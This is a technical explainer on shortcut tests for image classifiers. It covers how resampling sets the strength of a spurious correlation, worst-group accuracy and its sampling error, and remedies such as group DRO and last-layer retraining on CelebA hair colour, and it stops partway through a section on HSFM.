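# Resampled shortcut tests for image classifiers: CelebA hair colour, MetaShift, CLEVR-Hans and ConCon

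## Shortcuts, groups and how resampling changes a dataset

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "cat" or "dog", to a picture. Engineers usually build one by running labelled images through a neural network and adjusting the network's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. Standard training, which research papers call empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss over the training set, where loss is a number that grows as an answer gets worse. That average does not depend on which part of the picture produced the answer.

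A network can therefore reach a low average loss in a way its makers never intended. The standard example is Waterbirds, a dataset for telling waterbirds from landbirds. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes 95% of the training waterbirds as appearing in front of water and 95% of the landbirds in front of land. A network that used only the background would be right on 95% of the training images but wrong on every waterbird in front of land. Such a rule is a shortcut, meaning it works on the training data but relies on a feature irrelevant to the intended task.

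A shortcut test exposes this kind of failure by training a classifier on images in which an irrelevant feature predicts the label, then measuring its accuracy on images in which that feature no longer helps. The CelebA hair colour and MetaShift tests use existing photographs, while CLEVR-Hans and ConCon use computer-rendered scenes. In all four, the designer must control how often each kind of image appears.

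### What makes an attribute spurious

The background in Waterbirds is a spurious attribute, a feature that is correlated with the label in training but does not define it. *Causal Effect Regularization* (Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma, 2023) describes this in causal terms, as an attribute that can change without changing the label. A duck moved from a pond to a forest is still a waterbird. The CLEVR-Hans and ConCon papers call a spurious attribute a confounder when a designer has deliberately put it in the training data.

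*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that researchers have not agreed on one formal definition of a shortcut. In the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), David Steinmann and colleagues begin with a person deciding which input features are relevant to the task. Any correlation between the label and another feature is then spurious, and a model takes a shortcut when it bases its decisions on that correlation. The same feature can be relevant to one task and spurious in another. If the task were to guess a bird's type from its habitat, the background would be relevant and the plumage spurious.

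*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines shortcuts in terms of information instead. It splits the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training the spurious part carries information about the target that the core part lacks, and during deployment it carries none. This definition suits noisy problems like the one in that paper, predicting how well an algorithm will perform. It suits rendered images less well, because if the objects in a scene fix the label exactly, the background cannot add any information about it. A network can still use the background to predict the label. The survey's definition covers that case, and the survey stresses that a correlation can be spurious even when it holds without exception.

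The survey also distinguishes two origins of correlations. World-induced correlations exist outside any dataset, such as waterbirds spending more time near water. Sampling-induced correlations come from how someone gathered the images, as when only the waterbird photographs carry a photographer's signature. Strengthening a natural correlation by resampling combines both origins. The survey lists both for CelebA hair colour and MetaShift, but only sampling for CLEVR-Hans and ConCon.

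### A dataset as a mixture of groups

A group is all the images that share one label and one value of the spurious attribute. Waterbirds has four groups: waterbirds on water, waterbirds on land, landbirds on land and landbirds on water. Waterbirds on land and landbirds on water are minority groups, which are rare in training and break the usual link between bird and background. Their training images are counterexamples, images on which the shortcut gives the wrong label. Some papers call counterexamples "bias-conflicting" and the other images "bias-aligning".

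Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, write the training data as a mixture of such groups:

P_train = Σ α_g P_g

Here P_g is the distribution of images in group g, such as waterbirds on land. The weight α_g is that group's share of the dataset, and the weights add up to one. The test distribution combines the same P_g with different weights β_g, giving P_test = Σ β_g P_g.

Resampling changes how often each group appears without changing the images within the groups. The designer picks a new number of images for each group and draws that many at random from it. Because every image in a group is equally likely to be drawn, the images drawn from group g still follow P_g. Only the first factor changes in the probability of drawing image x from group g, which goes from α_g P_g(x) to α′_g P_g(x). Wiles, Gowal and colleagues at DeepMind base their framework in *A Fine-Grained Analysis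 on Distribution Shift* (2021) on the same assumption, for any number of attributes. They assume that the mix of attributes changes between training and test, while the process that generates images from attributes stays the same.

This makes the tests interpretable, because a drop in accuracy between two mixtures of the same groups cannot be caused by blurrier photographs or unfamiliar breeds. In practice the equality is only approximate. A handful of images only roughly represents P_g, and drawing the same images repeatedly increases the group's weight without adding variety. The group annotations also have to be correct.

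Suppose the task is to tell cups from bowls, and every photograph shows the object on a wooden or a marble table. The designer has 100 training photographs in each of the four groups, and a separate test set also split evenly among them.

| Group | Available for training | After resampling | Test set | Answer from the table alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup on wood | 100 | 95 | 100 | right |
| Cup on marble | 100 | 5 | 100 | wrong |
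| Bowl on wood | 100 | 5 | 100 | wrong |
| Bowl on marble | 100 | 95 | 100 | right |

Resampling changes the group weights from 0.25 each to 0.475 for cups on wood and bowls on marble, and 0.025 for cups on marble and bowls on wood. A classifier that uses only the table, answering "cup" for wood and "bowl" for marble, is then right on 190 of the 200 training images (95%) but on only 200 of the 400 test images (50%), which is chance. A classifier that recognises cups by their shape does not lose accuracy between training and test.

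### Removing the shortcut at test time

One way to stop a classifier from scoring well by using the shortcut is to balance the test set, as in the table, so that every group is equally common and the attribute does not predict the class. The other way is to keep the test images in their existing proportions and score each group separately. The lowest group score is the worst-group accuracy. The table-only classifier scores 100%, 0%, 0% and 100% on the four groups, so its worst-group accuracy is zero.

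Average accuracy on an unbalanced test set does neither, because the large groups dominate the average. Suppose a classifier relies only partly on the table and scores 98% on the two common groups and 60% on the two rare ones. Its average accuracy is 96.1% on test images in the training proportions and 79% on a balanced set, and its worst-group accuracy is 60%. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) reports a similar gap for standard training on Waterbirds, with 97.3% accuracy on average and 72.6% on the worst group.

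Unlike average accuracy, worst-group accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy for every possible test mix of the groups. This is because accuracy on any mix is a weighted average of the group accuracies, which cannot fall below the smallest of them. Yang and colleagues apply the same fact to training, where training for the worst mixture of groups is equivalent to training for the worst single group.

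Accuracy measured on a small group is noisy. If the cup-and-bowl test set copied the training proportions, with five images in each rare group, each image would account for 20 percentage points of its group's accuracy. The standard error of the measured accuracy is √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the true accuracy on the group and n is the number of test images in it. At a true accuracy of 60%, the standard error is about 22 points with five images and about 5 points with a hundred.

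Taking the minimum across groups adds a downward bias to the noise, because it selects whichever group scored low by chance. With two rare groups of five images, both with a true accuracy of 60%, the chance that at least one scores 40% or less is above one half. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) argues more generally that adding groups can only lower the expected worst-group score, and that the effect is stronger when groups are small. To reduce it, the paper scores several of the worst groups together instead of only the worst one.

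A balanced test set avoids tiny groups, but the rarest group limits its size unless somebody collects more images. Its overall score can also be ambiguous. A classifier that follows the shortcut perfectly and one that guesses on every image might both score 50%, and only the group scores distinguish them. A low worst-group score does not prove that the classifier uses a shortcut either, because some images, such as white cups on white marble, may simply be hard to classify. Training the same network on an equally large balanced set, and checking whether that group's score improves, would show whether a shortcut caused the low score.

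Scores under these different rules are not interchangeable, even on the same photographs. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) therefore defines a benchmark as a dataset together with an evaluation metric.

### How strong is the shortcut?

Correlation strength is the share of training images whose label the spurious attribute predicts correctly. In the cup-and-bowl training set it is 95%, and in a balanced set with two labels it is 50%. Papers often build several versions of one dataset at different strengths. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025), for instance, repeats its experiments on handwritten digits at a strength of 77.5% instead of 87.5%. The results are better throughout, but the trends are the same.

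*OOD-Chameleon* (Jiang and Teney, 2024) generalises this to datasets with two labels and two attribute values. The designer chooses a training set size n and three numbers between 0 and 1: the correlation strength s, the share l of images with the first label, and the share c with the first attribute value. Four linear equations determine the four group sizes from these numbers. For example, the group with the first label and the first attribute value gets n(s + l + c − 1)/2 images. With n = 200, s = 0.95 and l = c = 0.5, that is 95, as in the invented example. The test set stays balanced.

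Some requested mixtures are impossible. If 90% of the images show cups and half of all tables are wood, table and object can match in at most 60% of the images. Solving for the group sizes needed for a 95% match would give one group a negative number of images. Other requests fail because the source has too few images. Jiang and Teney built 720 resampled datasets, each with its own training and test images, from CelebA, a large collection of celebrity faces, but only 129 from MetaShift, partly because its groups were too small for some of the mixtures they wanted.

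Correlation strength can be misleading when one label is much more common than the other. Take 1,000 photographs: 720 cups on wood, 180 cups on marble, 20 bowls on wood and 80 bowls on marble. The table matches the object in 800 of them, so the correlation strength is 80%. But a classifier that always answered "cup" would be right on 900. Attribute-only accuracy, the best accuracy a classifier could reach if it saw only the spurious attribute, is more useful for comparing datasets. To compute it, count the images that have the most common label for their attribute value and divide by the total. Here it is 720 plus 180 out of 1,000, or 90%. When labels and attribute values are both evenly split, as in the cup-and-bowl training set, attribute-only accuracy equals correlation strength.

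The background alone gives 95% accuracy on Waterbirds, while standard training gets 97.3% on images in the training proportions, so the network must also be using something about the bird. Its 72.6% accuracy on the worst group also suggests this, because a rule based only on the background would score zero there. If a network only matched the accuracy available from the attribute alone, we couldn't tell whether it had learned the task at all.

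Attribute-only accuracy cannot predict how much a network will rely on the attribute. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity from its availability. Predictivity is the probability that the feature alone gives the right label, which is close to attribute-only accuracy. Availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input. They built artificial datasets in which the core feature was right 90% of the time and varied both properties of the shortcut. When the shortcut was right only 85% of the time but had 64 times the amplitude in the input, networks relied on it more than an optimal classifier would, and the excess was larger in deeper networks.

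Experiments on images gave the same result. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours each predicted the label, and ResNet-18, a common image network, relied more on the larger shape's colour even when it was the less reliable predictor. Backgrounds fill most of a photograph, which may be why models use them as shortcuts so readily. Wiles and colleagues found a related asymmetry in simple drawings of coloured shapes. Every method they tried was almost perfectly accurate when the label was colour and some shapes were missing from training, but the methods did worse when the label was shape and some colours were missing.

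The two properties are not independent either. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) tested several correlation strengths and found that a shortcut's availability rose with the correlation. Two datasets with the same attribute-only accuracy can therefore differ considerably in difficulty, and raising that accuracy within one dataset should usually make a model more likely to use the shortcut.

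### What amplification costs

Designers often want a stronger correlation than their photographs provide, and the easiest way to get one is to discard minority images. In the cup-and-bowl example, this raised the correlation strength from 50% to 95%, but it also cut the number of counterexamples from 200 to 10 and halved the training set. If the classifier then fails on cups on marble, there are at least two possible explanations. The shortcut may have become more useful to the classifier, or five pictures of cups on marble may be too few to learn what such a cup looks like, regardless of the other images.

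Many published sweeps leave these explanations tangled. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) cuts the share of counterexamples in a set of coloured digits from 20% to 10%, 5% and 1%, and the worst-group accuracy of the paper's own training method slips from 98.4% to 95.1%. In a training set of fixed size, the number of counterexamples falls twentyfold along with the share. Wiles and colleagues set up their spurious-correlation tests by taking all the images that follow the link and adding N images from a distribution without it. Raising N weakens the correlation and supplies more counterexamples in one step. (N is not quite the number of counterexamples. With three shapes and three colours, about a third of the added images follow the link by chance.)

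One way to separate these effects is to hold the correlation strength fixed and vary the size of the whole set, so that 10 counterexamples among 200 images become 100 among 2,000. Dharmasiri and colleagues did this by training networks on random subsets of Waterbirds, which roughly preserve the 95% link, while holding the number of training steps constant. Average accuracy stayed high even for very small subsets, but worst-group accuracy fell substantially. The smallest group in the full training set has only 56 images by Yang and colleagues' count, so a random tenth would contain five or six of them. The number of counterexamples evidently matters apart from their share, although a smaller set also has fewer ordinary examples of each bird. Wiles and colleagues ran a similar check for rare attribute values, varying the total number of images while keeping the rare ones at one in a thousand.

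The opposite option is to fix the number of counterexamples and vary the rest. *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025) does this for one class in a set of tissue images from several hospitals, where the hospital is the confounder. The rarer class always had 100 images, 90% of them with the confounder, and only the surplus of the other class changed. Accuracy averaged over the groups was lowest with the smallest surplus, rose with a moderate one and dropped again when the imbalance became severe. Results therefore differed considerably even though the rarer class always had about ten counterexamples. The comparison is imperfect because the balance between the classes changes too.

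Such designs need many images. For 95% of images to follow the link, a dataset with 100 counterexamples also needs 1,900 images that follow it. A collection with 100 photographs per group cannot supply them.

### Photographs and rendered scenes

Resampling can only rearrange existing pictures. With rendering software, a designer instead writes rules, such as making every large cube in a class grey, and generates as many scenes as the test needs. The rules can set a group's weight to exactly zero in training, and the same software can then generate that group for the test. A designer working with photographs can also delete a whole group, but a few of its images may remain because of wrong annotations, and the test still needs real pictures of the rare combination. Rendered scenes are less realistic, however. The designer now controls P_g as well as the weights, and a few plain solids on a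 grey floor look very different from a street scene.

With a weight of zero, the training set has no images from outside the correlation and the correct label is ill defined, so Wiles and colleagues always add at least one. If every training cup stands on wood and every bowl on marble, the labels could equally well mean "cup" and "bowl" or "wood" and "marble". Nothing in the training data would then show that a network that classifies by table surface is wrong.

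The survey grades shortcuts as perfect, semi-perfect or soft. A perfect shortcut occurs in only one class and in every image of that class. A semi-perfect one also occurs in only one class, but not necessarily in every image, and a soft one can vary even within a class. The survey grades CLEVR-Hans and ConCon as semi-perfect, MetaShift as soft and CelebA hair colour as perfect. The CelebA grade is hard to accept because the spurious attribute is gender, and Yang and colleagues counted training images for every combination of gender and hair colour.

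The grades limit which remedies can work. The survey sorts remedies by whether they act on the dataset, on the model during training, or at the moment of use. It sorts detection methods by whether they examine a model's performance, its response to altered inputs, its explanations or the causal structure of the data. Group DRO, which trains a model to minimise the loss on the worst group, has no counterexamples to learn from when the counterexample groups are empty. A method in which a person marks the irrelevant feature and training penalises the network for using it can easily handle a perfect shortcut. A ranking of methods on one test may therefore depend more on the weights in that test's training set than on the methods.

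*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* notes that high accuracy once the shortcut is gone mainly confirms that the model avoids the shortcut its testers knew about. A network that has stopped using the table might now use the lighting instead. If the lighting also correlates with the label in the test photographs, balancing the tables will not reveal this.

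## CelebA hair colour in its original proportions

In 2015, Ziwei Liu and colleagues released CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 celebrity photographs from the internet. Paid annotators labelled the faces for 40 attributes, according to *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022). In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues made a shortcut test from two of these attributes. The classifier has to decide whether a person is blond, and the spurious attribute is gender, which the dataset records under the name "Male".

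Sagawa and colleagues used CelebA's official training, validation and test sets without resampling them, so the link between gender and hair colour is the one already in the photographs. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) lists the size of each group. The validation set is for choosing settings, such as how long to train.

| Group | Training | Share of training | Validation | Test |
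|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-blond women | 71,629 | 44.0% | 8,535 | 9,767 |
| Non-blond men | 66,874 | 41.1% | 8,276 | 7,535 |
| Blond women | 22,880 | 14.1% | 2,874 | 2,480 |
| Blond men | 1,387 | 0.9% | 182 | 180 |

### What the counts imply

Papers usually introduce this test by pointing out that about 94% of the blond people are women (e.g. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues, 2023, *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*). But only 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond, so "not blond" is the more common label for both. Knowing only the gender therefore doesn't improve accuracy. The attribute-only accuracy is 85.1%, the same as answering "not blond" every time. The rule "women are blond and men are not" is right on only 55.1% of the images.

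Gender can still influence a network that also uses the hair. To minimize training errors when hair is in shadow or between light brown and blond, a classifier should combine the visual evidence with how common blond hair is for that gender. The training set has about 3 non-blond women for every blond woman, but 48 non-blond men for every blond man. If hair of each colour looks the same on men and women, the visual evidence for "blond" has to be about 15 times stronger for a man than for a woman. Such a classifier would therefore label doubtful cases "not blond" much more often for men.

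The shortcut is also one-sided, because the training set contains plenty of evidence that women can be non-blond but very little that men can be blond. Of the 73,016 counterexamples to the rule "women are blond and men are not", 71,629 are non-blond women and 1,387 are blond men. *SAGE* (2026) accordingly lists blond men as the only minority group.

*Out of Spuriousity* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2024) swaps the figures for blond and non-blond women, giving blond women as 44% of the data and non-blond women as 14%. If that were correct, gender would predict hair colour in about 85% of images, and the shortcut would be much stronger. Some papers, including *HSFM* (2026), build versions with a stronger link, but they have to resample CelebA to get it.

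The original test also combines the effects of a gender shortcut and class imbalance. A classifier that labelled every image "not blond" would score zero on blond men without using gender. It would also score zero on blond women, so comparing the two blond groups helps to separate the two effects.

### Group DRO and why it needed regularisation

Sagawa and colleagues took a ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, already trained on other photographs, and trained it further on CelebA for 50 epochs, or passes through the training set. With standard training, the model's average accuracy on the test set was 94.8%, and its accuracy on the worst group was 41.1%. Always answering "not blond" would score 86.7% on average.

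The average and worst-group scores show that the failure was specific to men. An average of 94.8% means about 1,040 errors on the 19,962 test images. The group with 41.1% accuracy must be the blond men, because that accuracy on any other group would produce more than 1,040 errors. The network was right on 74 of the 180 blond men and wrong on 106. Even if all its other errors were on blond women, it would still have classified about 62% of those women correctly. Class imbalance affects both blond groups, so it does not by itself explain a gap of at least 21 percentage points.

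Their remedy was group DRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the loss on the worst group,

max over groups g of (1/n_g) Σ ℓ(θ; x_i, y_i),

where θ stands for the network's parameters, the sum runs over the n_g training images in group g, and ℓ is the loss on one image. During training the algorithm keeps a weight for each group. It raises the weights of groups with a high loss, and scales each change to the network by the weight of the group that the image came from. This requires a gender label for every training image, though not for test images.

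At first group DRO made no difference, and it also scored 41.1% on the worst group. Both networks had memorised the training set, with at least 99.9% training accuracy on every group. When the loss is close to zero on every image, the average loss and the worst-group loss are both close to zero, so a network that nearly minimises one also nearly minimises the other. The groups differed in their generalisation gap, the drop in accuracy from training to test images, which was about 5 points on average and 59 points for blond men.

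Sagawa and colleagues then used two forms of regularisation to stop the network from memorising. One was an ℓ2 penalty, which adds a multiple of the sum of the squared parameters to the loss. They raised that multiple from 0.0001 to 0.1. The other was early stopping, which ended training after a single epoch.

| Regularisation | Method | Worst group, training | Worst group, test | Average, test |
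|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual penalty, 50 epochs | Standard | 99.9% | 41.1% | 94.8% |
| Usual penalty, 50 epochs | Group DRO | 100.0% | 41.1% | 94.7% |
| Strong penalty | Standard | 40.4% | 37.8% | 95.8% |
| Strong penalty | Group DRO | 93.4% | 86.7% | 93.5% |
| One epoch | Standard | 14.2% | 25.0% | 94.6% |
| One epoch | Group DRO | 85.1% | 88.3% | 91.8% |

Regularisation kept the network from fitting every training image, so the training objective determined which images it got wrong. Getting every blond man wrong adds less than one point to the average error, so standard training does little to prevent those errors, and its worst-group score fell under both kinds of regularisation. Under group DRO, those errors would dominate the objective. The strong penalty also shrank the generalisation gap for blond men, from 59 points to about 7 under group DRO, so good training accuracy carried over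 to new faces. Average accuracy fell by one to three points.

Because small groups usually have larger generalisation gaps, Sagawa and colleagues also tried adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a tuned constant. The added term is about seven times as large for blond men as for non-blond women. It raised the worst-group score from 86.7% to 87.8%, which amounts to two more blond men classified correctly out of 180.

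### Balancing the groups by resampling

Resampling can weaken a correlation as well as strengthen one, so a simpler remedy is to make the four groups equally common in training. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, distinguish three ways of balancing a dataset:

- Subsetting deletes images until every group is as small as the smallest. On CelebA this leaves 1,387 images per group, or 5,548 in all, which is 3.4% of the training set.
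- Upsampling keeps every image but draws from each group equally often. Each blond man then appears about 52 times as often as each non-blond woman.
- Upweighting draws images as usual but multiplies the loss on the rarer groups, which has the same effect as upsampling on average.

All three can also balance the classes instead of the groups, which requires no gender labels. LaBonte and colleagues mostly studied this version. With equal numbers of blond and non-blond images, there are about 8 non-blond men for every blond man instead of 48, and about one non-blond woman for every two blond women. Accuracy on blond men should therefore improve, but the evidence for "blond" still has to be 15 times stronger for a man than for a woman. Unlike group balancing, class balancing leaves hair colour linked to gender, and it even makes gender informative on its own. The rule "women are blond and men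 are not" would be right on 71% of the training images, compared with 50% for a constant answer.

Sagawa and colleagues compared group upsampling with standard training and group DRO. For each method, they tried several penalty strengths and kept the epoch with the best worst-group accuracy on the validation set. Worst-group accuracy was 47.8% with standard training, 83.3% with upsampling and 88.9% with group DRO. Upsampling, which weights the groups equally, therefore achieved most of the improvement. Equal weights may not be the best ones, because some groups are harder to fit than others. For convex losses, which have no misleading local minima, they proved that some fixed set of weights leads to the group DRO solution. They also gave a small non-convex example in which no fixed weights do. The proof does not cover neural networks, whose losses are non-convex.

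The 83.3% depended on when training stopped. When Hill and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CelebA, worst-group accuracy fell sharply during training if they balanced the groups by upsampling or upweighting, but not if they used subsetting. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, found the same with group reweighting. Its worst-group accuracy was about 84% with early stopping and 49% without it.

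LaBonte and colleagues saw a similar collapse with class balancing. They believe the cause is overfitting to blond men, whose images the network sees far more often or with far more weight. This fits the earlier result with group DRO, because once a network has memorised the 1,387 blond men, their loss is close to zero and multiplying it by 52 changes little. LaBonte and colleagues trained for about three times the usual number of steps on CelebA, which probably made the collapse worse, and found that well-timed early stopping seems to prevent it.

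Subsetting avoids the repetition. In LaBonte and colleagues' experiments, it was the best class-balancing method on CelebA, reaching a worst-group accuracy of 74.1% without gender labels. It suits CelebA because it deletes only non-blond images, which are split almost evenly between men and women. It keeps all the images of blond men, so their share of the training set rises from 0.9% to 2.9%. On Waterbirds, the same procedure deletes many of the rare images of landbirds on water, and worst-group accuracy falls.

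### Retraining only the last layer

A neural network classifier has a feature extractor, which turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a last layer, which weights and adds those numbers to produce a label. Deep feature reweighting, a method by Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, keeps the feature extractor from a network with standard training and fits a new last layer on unseen images, with equal numbers from each group. Hill and colleagues used half of CelebA's validation set for this. That half contains about 91 blond men, so a balanced subset has only about 364 images.

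Retraining the last layer on this small set removes most of the failure. Izmailov and colleagues report that it raised the worst-group accuracy of standard training on CelebA from about 44% to 89%. Group DRO with early stopping had a worst-group accuracy of about 91% both before and after retraining. Standard training had evidently learned features that identify blond hair on men, but the last layer combined them badly with features that indicate gender.

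Izmailov and colleagues found that strong regularisation was not needed to learn good features, and that group DRO's gains came largely from weighting the features better. The choice of network and its pretraining mattered more for the quality of the features.

*BiasFlow* (2026) objects that high worst-group accuracy does not show that the feature extractor has stopped encoding the spurious attribute. Last-layer retraining, for example, improves this accuracy without changing the features. But a shortcut is a decision rule, and a network can encode gender without using it to decide hair colour. The objection matters more if someone later reuses the features for another task, where a new last layer might rely on gender again.

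Hill and colleagues asked why retraining works even when the new images seem as unbalanced as the training set. They first suspected a side effect of long training, in which the features of all images in a class converge on one point, but they found no sign of this within the usual training time. They then varied the ratio of minority to majority images from 0.05 to 1, separately for the first training stage and the retraining stage, keeping the amount of data constant. Retraining gave significant gains only when its images were better balanced than those of the first stage. The evidence is weaker for CelebA than for some other datasets. Scores from retraining and standard training at matching ratios had an average correlation of about 0.74 on CelebA, compared with more than 0.9 on Waterbirds.

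Some versions of the method retrain without gender labels. In *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023), balancing only the classes achieved an average of 94% of the performance of full group balancing across four datasets, compared with 76% for no balancing. Qiu and colleagues weight each retraining image by exp(−γp), where p is the probability that the first network gave to the correct label and γ controls how strongly the weight depends on p. They multiply this weight by a correction for class size. Blond men receive large weights because the first network is often wrong about them. Hill and colleagues attribute the success of both methods mainly to this indirect balancing of the groups.

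### Scores from 2019 to 2026

Le and colleagues compared several newer methods. SPARE groups images by the network's outputs early in training and then balances the groups. PruSC, their own method, clusters a trained network's features and removes about half of the network's connections, so that images of the same class end up close together even if they began in different clusters.

| Method | Source of the score | Gender labels used | Worst group |
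|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | Sagawa and colleagues | validation | 47.8% |
| Standard training | Le and colleagues | none | 49.7% |
| Group upsampling | Sagawa and colleagues | training and validation | 83.3% |
| Last-layer retraining | Le and colleagues | balanced retraining set | 88.3% |
| Group DRO | Sagawa and colleagues | training and validation | 88.9% |
| Group DRO | *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* | training and validation | 89.3% |
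| PruSC | Le and colleagues | none | 89.7% |
| SPARE | Le and colleagues | validation | 90.3% |
| ConvNeXt with last-layer retraining | Izmailov and colleagues | balanced retraining set | 92% |

The highest score here, 92%, dates from 2022 and comes from a newer network, ConvNeXt, rather than a new way of balancing. The 89.3% for group DRO comes from a comparison published in October 2026 and exceeds the 2019 result by less than one blond man out of 180. Most notably, PruSC reaches about the same level without any gender labels.

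These scores are not all independent. For example, Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer (2024) list group DRO in *ExMap* at 88.9% on the worst group and 92.9% on average, the same as in 2019, and explain that they took many of their comparison scores from earlier papers. Results also differ when researchers rerun a method. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* reports only 80% for group DRO with full group labels.

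Some methods also have an advantage because of how researchers choose their settings. In Sagawa and colleagues' study alone, standard training scored 25.0%, 37.8%, 41.1% and 47.8%, depending on the penalty, the length of training and the choice of epoch. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) reduces this problem by giving every method the same ResNet-50, optimiser settings and number of steps (20 epochs on CelebA). It evaluates methods that don't need group labels at the last epoch, and allows those that do to be evaluated at their best validation epoch.

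### How much 180 faces can show

At a true accuracy of 90%, the standard error for a group of 180 images is 2.2 percentage points, so the scores from 88.3% to 90.3% in the table are too close to rank. Le and colleagues report a spread of only 0.3 points for SPARE, PruSC and group DRO, but that measures variation between training runs. Every run is tested on the same 180 faces, so the spread does not show how much the score might change with a different sample of 180 blond men.

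Sagawa and colleagues reported sampling errors of 2.3 points for group DRO and 2.8 for upsampling. They explained that they could make more images of the rare groups for Waterbirds, where they had pasted the birds onto the backgrounds themselves, but not for CelebA. The test still easily separates standard training from a good remedy, since the gap between 41.1% and 88.9% is about eleven times its standard error.

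Comparing two classifiers face by face would be more precise than comparing their totals, because many faces are easy or hard for both. If they disagreed on 12 of the 180 men, the standard error of the difference would be at most about 1.9 points, compared with 3.2 if the scores came from separate sets of faces. The face-by-face comparison requires each classifier's individual predictions, which a table of averages does not contain.

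The hair labels also introduce error. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that CelebA's labels are known to be inconsistent and partly inaccurate. Even a small error rate matters because non-blond men greatly outnumber blond men. If annotators had wrongly marked 1% of the non-blond men as blond, about 75 of the 180 "blond men" in the test set would be mislabelled, and some of the apparent failures of standard training would be correct answers.

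The group DRO results limit how much label errors can explain. The network that scored 88.9% agreed with the labels of 160 of the 180 blond men. It was also right on at least 88.9% of the non-blond men, so it was not simply calling most men blond. If the label errors were random, they could affect little more than a tenth of the blond men, which is too few to explain most of the 106 failures under standard training. They could explain why so many methods stop near 90%, since a perfect classifier would lose about one percentage point for every two wrong labels. Checking the 180 test photographs by hand would take little time and would help settle whether they do.

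### Gender as a bundle of cues

The spurious attribute in Waterbirds is a visible background, but no single part of a photograph contains a person's gender. The reproducibility study calls gender arguably the most complex of the confounders it examined, because a network has to combine many simpler features, none exclusive to one gender. Le and colleagues name several attributes that might themselves act as shortcuts, including heavy make-up, lipstick, youth, pale skin and having no beard. A network might therefore fail on bearded men rather than on men in general.

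Le and colleagues trained a network to predict hair colour, then clustered the training images by their features to see which attributes the network separated. With four clusters, 95.6% of the images had the most common hair colour in their cluster and 96.5% had the most common gender. Putting every image in a single cluster would give 85.1% for hair colour but only 58.1% for gender, so clustering raised the gender figure much more. Among the non-blond people, those with beards and those marked as young also formed separate regions, although training had used neither label. This shows that the features contain these attributes, but not that the network used each of them to predict hair colour.

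Sagawa and colleagues came closer to testing whether one cue can stand in for gender. They replaced the gender label in group DRO with "Wearing Lipstick" and added four attributes as distractions: eyeglasses, smiling, a double chin and an oval face. Together with hair colour, these gave 64 groups. The resulting network's worst-group accuracy on the four original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% using the gender label and 37.8% for standard training with the same penalty. Using lipstick instead of gender kept most of the improvement. A remedy can therefore work without an exact definition of the shortcut, but the result also makes it harder to say that the network used gender itself rather than make-up.

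Testing every combination of cues would split the 180 blond men into still smaller groups, with larger sampling errors. Le and colleagues instead examine one attribute at a time. For each attribute, they report accuracy on its rarest combination with hair colour, and compare accuracy on the official test set with accuracy on a set in which the attribute and hair colour are unrelated. This keeps the groups larger but can miss failures that occur only when two cues appear together, such as a beard and short hair.

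## CelebA hair colour resampled to strengthen the link with gender

Most women and most men in the original CelebA are not blond, so guessing hair colour from gender is no more accurate than always answering "not blond". Researchers who want a stronger shortcut have to change the group sizes. Several of the resampled datasets still have CelebA in their names, so a "CelebA" score can come from a training set in which gender alone predicts 71% of the labels or one in which it predicts 98%.

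### Balancing the classes

The mildest change is to delete images of non-blond people at random until the two classes are the same size. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) proposed balancing the classes or the groups as a remedy for shortcuts. In *HSFM*, Aryan Yazdan Parast and colleagues instead use the class-balanced set as their standard version of CelebA. It has 22,880 blond women, 1,387 blond men, 12,426 non-blond women and 11,841 non-blond men, or 24,267 images in each class. The validation and test sets keep their original proportions.

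Labelling women blond and men non-blond is now right on 34,721 of the 48,534 training images, so attribute-only accuracy is 71.5%.

It does not follow that the test is harder. A better guide is the odds ratio, which compares the odds against being blond for men and for women:

(non-blond men ÷ blond men) ÷ (non-blond women ÷ blond women).

In the original data, the evidence for "blond" has to be about 15 times stronger for a man than for a woman. Deleting non-blond people at random barely changes this factor (to 16), and LaBonte and colleagues found that balancing the classes this way raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA.

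### HSFM's results on the class-balanced version

HSFM is also the name of a method, a variant of last-layer retraining. It starts with the feature vectors of a class-balanced sample of training images, 1,024 per class on CelebA. The algorithm trains the last layer on these vectors for ten steps and measures the loss on a "hard set", the 256 validation images in each class with the highest loss. It then changes the vectors themselves to reduce that loss:

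H ← H − η ∇_H L_hard(W′(H)),

where H stands for the vectors, W′(H) for the last layer trained on them, and η for the step size. The hard set requires no gender labels, although the researchers use them on the validation set to choose settings. Blond men make up only 6% of the blond validation images, but probably much more of the hard set, because the first network so often gets them wrong.

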